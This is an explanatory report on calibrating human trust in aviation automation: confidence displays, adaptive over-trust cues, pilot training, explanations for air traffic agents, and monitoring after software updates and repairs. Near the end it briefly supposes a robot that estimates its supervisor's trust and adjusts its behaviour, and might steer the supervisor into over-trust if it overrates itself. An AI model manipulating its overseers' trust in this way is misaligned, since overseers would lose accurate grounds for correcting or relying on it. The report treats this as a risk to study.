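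The group with the lowest trust isn't always the one that blocks a service, so even the lowest score, which seems best suited to the manufacturer's question, can identify the wrong group. Suppose the pilots will work with a system if their trust is at least 0.4, because they can take over, while the regulator requires 0.9. If the pilots' trust is 0.45 and the regulator's is 0.7, the pilots will cooperate and the regulator will refuse. The manufacturer should therefore compare each group's trust with that group's own threshold. The method can still leave out the objections of a household under the route entirely, because the household may have no power to block a service.

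Some scores combine an average with a partial veto. *AgentAudit* (2026) rates AI software agents on ten qualities from 0 to 100 and adds up the weighted ratings, but caps the total at 30 if security or either of two other critical qualities is rated 29.9 or lower. With equal weights, an agent with nine ratings of 90 and a security rating of 30 would score 84, but if its security rating fell by 0.1, its score would drop to 30. A cap like this could draw attention to a group that is about to block a service, but someone has to choose the rating that triggers it. *AgentAudit* also shows the ten ratings so that users can find the cause of a low total.

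Another possibility is to represent the four groups' views as a range, from 0.45 to 0.95, instead of a single number. *Opinion Pooling* includes methods that use imprecise probabilities in this way. The range makes the disagreement visible but doesn't show which groups are mistaken.

The table of gaps does show this, and it needs no weights, though it needs separate rows for calm air and gusts. The warranted level of trust is hard to determine because it is uncertain and can differ between groups that have seen different evidence, but a range is often enough. If the evidence supports anything from 0.6 to 0.8, the airline is still too confident and the pilots are not confident enough.

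## Methods for bringing trust into line

An airline's remote pilots may trust a landing system too little, or its managers may trust it too much. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) divides the remedies that researchers have tried into information, techniques that make people think before they decide, and training, and notes that they do not always work. Regulators and manufacturers can also publish evidence for outsiders to check. Any of these methods can raise trust without improving calibration, so it matters which of the two each test measured.

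### Showing the system's confidence

A pilot who knows only that an aid is right 80% of the time cannot tell when it is likely to be wrong. A confidence display shows an estimate of how likely the aid is to be right in the current case, which should improve the resolution of her trust.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display of continually updated confidence information from a neural-network aid that helped pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots flew 28 approaches each in a moving simulator. One group saw the display, while the other knew only the aid's overall reliability.

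The pilots with the display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not help, which matters because ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses. Their estimates of the aid's accuracy were more precise, which is evidence of better calibration and not just higher trust. But the pilots met ice far more often than they would in ordinary flying, where they might stop looking at the display after months without ice.

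The displayed confidence must be accurate. When a runway detector shows 90%, it should be right about 90% of the time. Suppose a detector shows 95% for every picture but is right 99% of the time on dry runways and 70% of the time on wet ones (invented figures). A remote pilot who believes the display will expect 5 errors in 100 wet landings and get 30. She would be better off with no display if she already knew to be wary of the detector in rain.

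Neural networks can easily produce misleading confidence figures. A network that classifies images gives each possible label a probability, and developers often use the highest one as the network's confidence. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) point out that this probability may not match how often the label is right. They trained a second network to estimate whether the first was correct, then compared the two kinds of confidence in two rounds of eight people each.

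Participants labelled 50 photographs with each version of the classifier. Both versions were right 80% of the time overall, but they recognised 99% of ships and only 50% of aeroplanes. The classifier displayed a request for help when its confidence was low, and participants decided whether to label the photograph themselves. When the confidence came from the second network, participants trusted the classifier about 40% more and the team's performance improved by about 5%. They also accepted fewer wrong labels and took over less often when the classifier was right.

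The evidence for better calibration is that both errors fell. The 40% rise in trust is harder to interpret because both versions were equally accurate, although a classifier that prompts for help at the right moments arguably deserves more trust. The few participants came from the laboratory that built the system.

People may also fail to use all the information in an accurate display. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* tested a tool that showed the probability of weather hazards along a flight path. A highly accurate version reduced the error in users' judgements by 41% compared with no tool, while a version closer in accuracy to current forecasts reduced it by 7%. Users' judgements were still much less well calibrated than the tool's figures. The study suggests training users and telling them how accurate the tool is, and calls for similar research with pilots.

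### Prompting people who rely too much or too little

A display that is always present is easy to ignore. Adaptive trust calibration instead uses software that monitors when a person relies on a system and prompts them only if they seem to rely on it too much or too little.

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested the idea with an online drone simulator. At each checkpoint along a road, participants either let the drone look for potholes automatically or examined a photograph themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time until a thunderstorm began after the sixth checkpoint, when its reliability fell to 50%. During the storm, participants who examined the photographs themselves were right about 86% of the time. An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

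The software treated choosing the automatic inspection during the storm as a sign of over-trust. If a participant chose it at least twice in three checkpoints, the software gave a cue just after the latest choice. Four groups received different cues and a fifth received none. The storm figures below cover the period in which cues could appear.

| Cue | Inspected manually in good weather | Inspected manually in the storm | Correct results in the storm |
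|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon eyes on the drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Message: "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |

All four groups that received a cue changed their behaviour significantly, while the group without one did not, despite the thunder and the reliability indicator. The message also improved sensitivity, with a d′ of 0.92 compared with 0.38 for the group without cues. The differences in correct results were not statistically significant, but they were about as large as expected. If manual inspections succeed 86% of the time and the others 50%, raising the share of manual inspections from 22% to 63% should raise the share of correct results from 58% to 73%.

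The message almost told people what to do, so they may have obeyed it without changing their opinion of the drone. Removing the message and observing what they did in the next storm could test this. The experiment also covered only over-trust, and its results exclude 78 of the 194 participants, who steered the drone off course and ran out of time.

The software also had an unusual advantage, because the experiment was designed to make manual inspection better in the storm. A real system would have to estimate its own chance of success and the pilot's. If the Caravan's software could reliably detect that it could not complete a landing, it could go around without waiting for the remote pilot to notice a prompt.

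The constant indicator failed in this experiment, but McGuirl and Sarter's constant display worked. Okamura and Yamada suggest that their participants needed more time to learn what the indicator meant for the drone's performance. The instructor pilots flew 28 approaches and already knew a great deal about flying, whereas the drone participants had less than nine minutes.

Chancey, Politowicz and Le Vie propose a more ambitious version for NASA in *Enabling Advanced Air Mobility Operations through Appropriate Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. Their software would infer what a remote operator believes about the system from her actions, eye movements and signs of fatigue or workload. If her beliefs seemed to differ from the designers' understanding, the software could change her display, direct her attention or prepare a training lesson.

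This proposal still needs testing. Chancey and colleagues suggest that developers could use it on air taxi passengers' displays without risk to safety. They also warn that software that misreads its user could make calibration worse. For example, a remote pilot might keep checking the wind because the route is new to her, and the software might wrongly reassure her. The designers' understanding is also an imperfect standard, as the gaps in Boeing's knowledge of MCAS showed.

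### Training with failures and limits

Training can change what a pilot expects before she has to decide. But telling her about a system's limit may not be enough, according to an experiment in *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024). In a flight simulator, 32 airline pilots chose diversion airports with the help of a tablet. The paper calls the tablet's software AI, but the software ranked airports by a hand-tuned formula. The researchers told the pilots that it used only the information in its table.

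Some pilots saw only a plain table. Others saw it with recommendations, with red highlights on possible problems at each airport throughout the flight, or with both. In one scenario, Hamburg closed and the software recommended Hanover. Many other flights were also diverting to Hanover, which was running out of space, but the table did not include traffic.

| What the pilots saw | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
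|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between 1 and 6 was statistically significant, and with eight pilots per group its size is very uncertain. The highlights may also have misled pilots. The software marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, and some pilots moved towards Hanover although they considered the wet runways harmless.

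The pilots who overlooked the traffic knew the rule about the table but did not apply it. A trainer could let pilots practise on cases where the missing information matters, so that they learn to look for it. Some participants suggested showing the recommendation only after the pilot has made a choice, which would force the pilot to think of options first. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but both pilots in the recommendation group who thought of the traffic had set the recommendations aside and worked through the problem on their own.

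Experiencing failures may also help. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* reports that people's trust can drop sharply after they see an AI make an error, but that conspicuous errors can improve calibration over time. Practice at the task itself can improve monitoring. In one flight simulation, participants who took over an automated engine-monitoring task for ten minutes afterward caught significantly more of the automation's errors than those whose task had stayed automated. This result does not show whether their trust became more accurate.

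Trainers, like researchers, have to show failures much more often than they really occur. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (2025), a presentation on NASA-supported research, criticises the project's own earlier experiments for error rates of about 30%. A trainer should also tell pilots the real rate, so that they learn to recognise a failure in the simulator without expecting one too often in flight.

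Reliability figures can also correct under-trust. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which people used an aid for identifying friendly and enemy forces. Those who knew how reliable the aid was relied on it more than those who did not. More reliance is an improvement only if the aid is good enough to justify it.

### Explanations

An explanation is useful if it helps a person recognise when a system is wrong. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked British controllers to comment while watching two computer agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules, and Falcon calculates the best combination of routes for several aircraft. For each aircraft, the display marked the other traffic that constrained the agent's choice. Falcon's display also showed its planned routes.

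The controllers used this information to find specific mistakes. Hawk, for example, flagged one aircraft catching up with another at 12 knots, a difference the controllers called "basically nothing". They found Falcon harder to interpret because it showed so much information. One controller became steadily more negative after an agent repeatedly failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft.

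An explanation that lowers trust in an agent works as intended if the agent controls traffic badly. But the controllers judged the agents by their own idea of good controlling, and Procter and colleagues note that controllers may not trust a safe agent that works differently. The findings are preliminary. The paper does not compare the controllers' trust with the agents' error rates or measure how much the controllers would rely on the agents, so it cannot show that calibration improved.

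How much a system should explain depends on when people will use the explanation. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a tool that lets controllers replay an agent's decisions step by step after an exercise, but calls this much detail an unnecessary burden in routine work. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* suggests that a recommendation with its reason, the system's confidence and the next action may be more useful to fighter pilots in combat than a full explanation.

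Pilots may also want a different kind of explanation from the one designers offer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 17 of the 32 pilots wondered what the software had taken into account, such as whether its fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three wondered why it had made a particular recommendation.

The evidence on passengers is about increasing trust. *Fly Away* (2025) cites a virtual reality study in which displaying an air taxi's path on the windscreen increased passengers' trust and sense of safety. A dangerous air taxi could display the same path, so the increase does not show that passengers' trust matched the aircraft's trustworthiness. Asking passengers whether they trust the aircraft by the right amount would not show this either. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* acknowledges this limitation in its own self-assessment questions.

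### Evidence that outsiders can check

Airlines, insurers and the public need evidence that does not depend entirely on the manufacturer's word. Opening the assurance case to outside review can help provide it. Suppose a manufacturer claims that the Caravan lands safely on dry runways in gusts of up to 20 knots. The assurance case would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the detector finds the runway, that the monitor catches its errors, and that the remote pilot can take over in time. Each would come with its evidence and assumptions. A reviewer might then notice that the remote pilots in the tests knew a failure was coming, and so reacted faster than they would in service.

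The 737 MAX case supports such reviews. An outside expert who saw Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions next to the ten-second simulator result would probably have questioned the assumption. But a reviewer can only assess what the manufacturer includes, so outsiders also need access to the original test records. Readers may also mistake a long document for a strong argument.

Independent evaluation adds evidence, but how much depends on who chooses the tests and whether they can publish bad results. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) uses a regulated assessment framework, so outsiders know what standard the agents had to meet. Several of the researchers also work on the project that is developing the agents, so the evaluation is not fully independent.

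Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. The FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which, with a few exceptions, gives pilots immunity from prosecution if they report mistakes and other safety problems. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) argues that such systems will probably need new categories for events involving AI. It adds that the immunity may need revisiting, because AI systems may report irregularities automatically, before the pilot decides whether to report them.

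Voluntary reports are a poor measure of how often something happens. Twice as many reports may mean twice as many problems, twice as many flights or a greater willingness to report. Voluntary reports probably also miss many cases of under-trust, because a pilot who takes over needlessly and lands safely may see nothing to report.

Companies should publish how much their systems have flown as well as how often they have failed. Suppose one operator has had two runway excursions in 10,000 automatic landings and another has had five in 100,000. The first operator's rate is four times the second's, even though it has had fewer excursions. Companies should also break these figures down by weather and software version, and report how many times a person had to prevent an accident. A company that counts only crashes could present a system as safe even if its supervisors had to prevent a crash every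 week.

Published figures can improve calibration only if people understand and believe them. The St. Louis experiment measured how a record of cargo flights affected people's willingness to fly, but not whether their trust was accurate. To test calibration, researchers could ask people to estimate the accident rates of two systems, one with a good record and one with a bad record, before and after reading the figures. Estimates should fall for the good system and rise for the bad one. The same test would work for assurance cases and independent evaluations.

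Stating a system's operating limits plainly avoids the need for much of the statistics. "Do not use in gusts above 20 knots or on snow" is more useful than "designed for demanding conditions", and it addresses the pilots' associations' objection to treating trust as branding. The limits differ between uses, and Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA is moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation. But the pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study had been told their software's limits plainly, and most of those who saw only recommendations still overlooked the traffic.

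### After an update or on a new route

A pilot's accurate trust in a system can become inaccurate when the software changes. If the manufacturer replaces version 4.2 of the landing system with 4.3, the pilot's two hundred good landings with 4.2 are evidence about software no longer in use. Retraining the runway detector may also make its displayed confidence inaccurate, particularly if that confidence comes from a separate network trained to predict the old detector's errors.

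An aircraft's record can become less relevant on a new route, even if its software has not changed. Santa Fe's airport, for example, is more than 6,000 feet above sea level, where thinner air makes an aircraft land faster over the ground, so a record from coastal airports is weaker evidence there. The airline should tell its remote pilots what has changed and which tests cover the change, and keep tighter limits until it has new evidence.

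Failed landings are too rare to reveal a change quickly, so the airline could monitor a more common warning sign. Suppose version 4.2 touched down more than 5 metres from the centreline in 2 of every 1,000 landings (all figures here are invented). If nothing had changed, the airline would expect one such landing in the first 500 with version 4.3. It could decide in advance how to respond to different counts.

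| Events in 500 landings | Chance of this if the rate is unchanged | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 8% | Examine the recordings and warn the remote pilots |
| 4 or more | 2% | Lower the wind limit and retrain the remote pilots for the new behaviour |
| 6 or more | 0.06% | Withdraw version 4.3 |

Six Caravans that each land four times a day would make about 500 landings in three weeks. If the airline repeated the check every three weeks, chance alone would lower the wind limit about once every three years. Missing a real problem is the greater danger. Even if the update had tripled the rate, there would be only a 35% chance of four or more events in the first 500 landings, so three quiet weeks are no reason to relax the limits.

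The airline also has to monitor its remote pilots. If the landings are as good as before but the pilots take over twice as often, they probably need better information. If the landings are worse and the pilots don't take over more often, they may not have noticed. In that case the airline should restrict the system immediately, because retraining the pilots takes time.

### After a failure and a repair

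Trust can recover completely after a failure. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had people drive a simulated car that could steer itself but sometimes needed them to take over. The drivers' trust fell immediately after the automation failed and later returned to its earlier level. They watched the system more closely when the failure began and less closely as soon as it ended.

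Whether trust should recover after a failure depends on what the person expected and what caused the failure. A remote pilot who expected one bad landing in 1,000, and sees her first after 1,000 landings, has little reason to trust the aircraft less. If she expected one in a million, she should become much more cautious and stay so until someone finds the cause. A few weeks of good landings would not justify her old level of trust.

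People's trust also responds differently to a system's performance. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) classified about 59% of 51 participants who supervised a robot as ambivalent in how their trust responded to performance, 33% as pessimistic and 8% as optimistic. After the same repair, an airline might have to persuade some remote pilots to use the system again and remind others that it had failed. The researchers plan to let the robot estimate its supervisor's trust and adjust its behaviour to guide that trust to an appropriate level. If the robot overestimated its own ability, it would guide the supervisor towards over-trust.

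A repaired system is a new version, so it needs new evidence. Engineers can recreate the conditions of the failure and check that the system now copes with them, but they also need new test landings in other conditions, in case the repair caused a different fault.

An airline whose supplier concealed the original fault would have better reason to trust the supplier again if the supplier began disclosing faults before regulators or customers found them.
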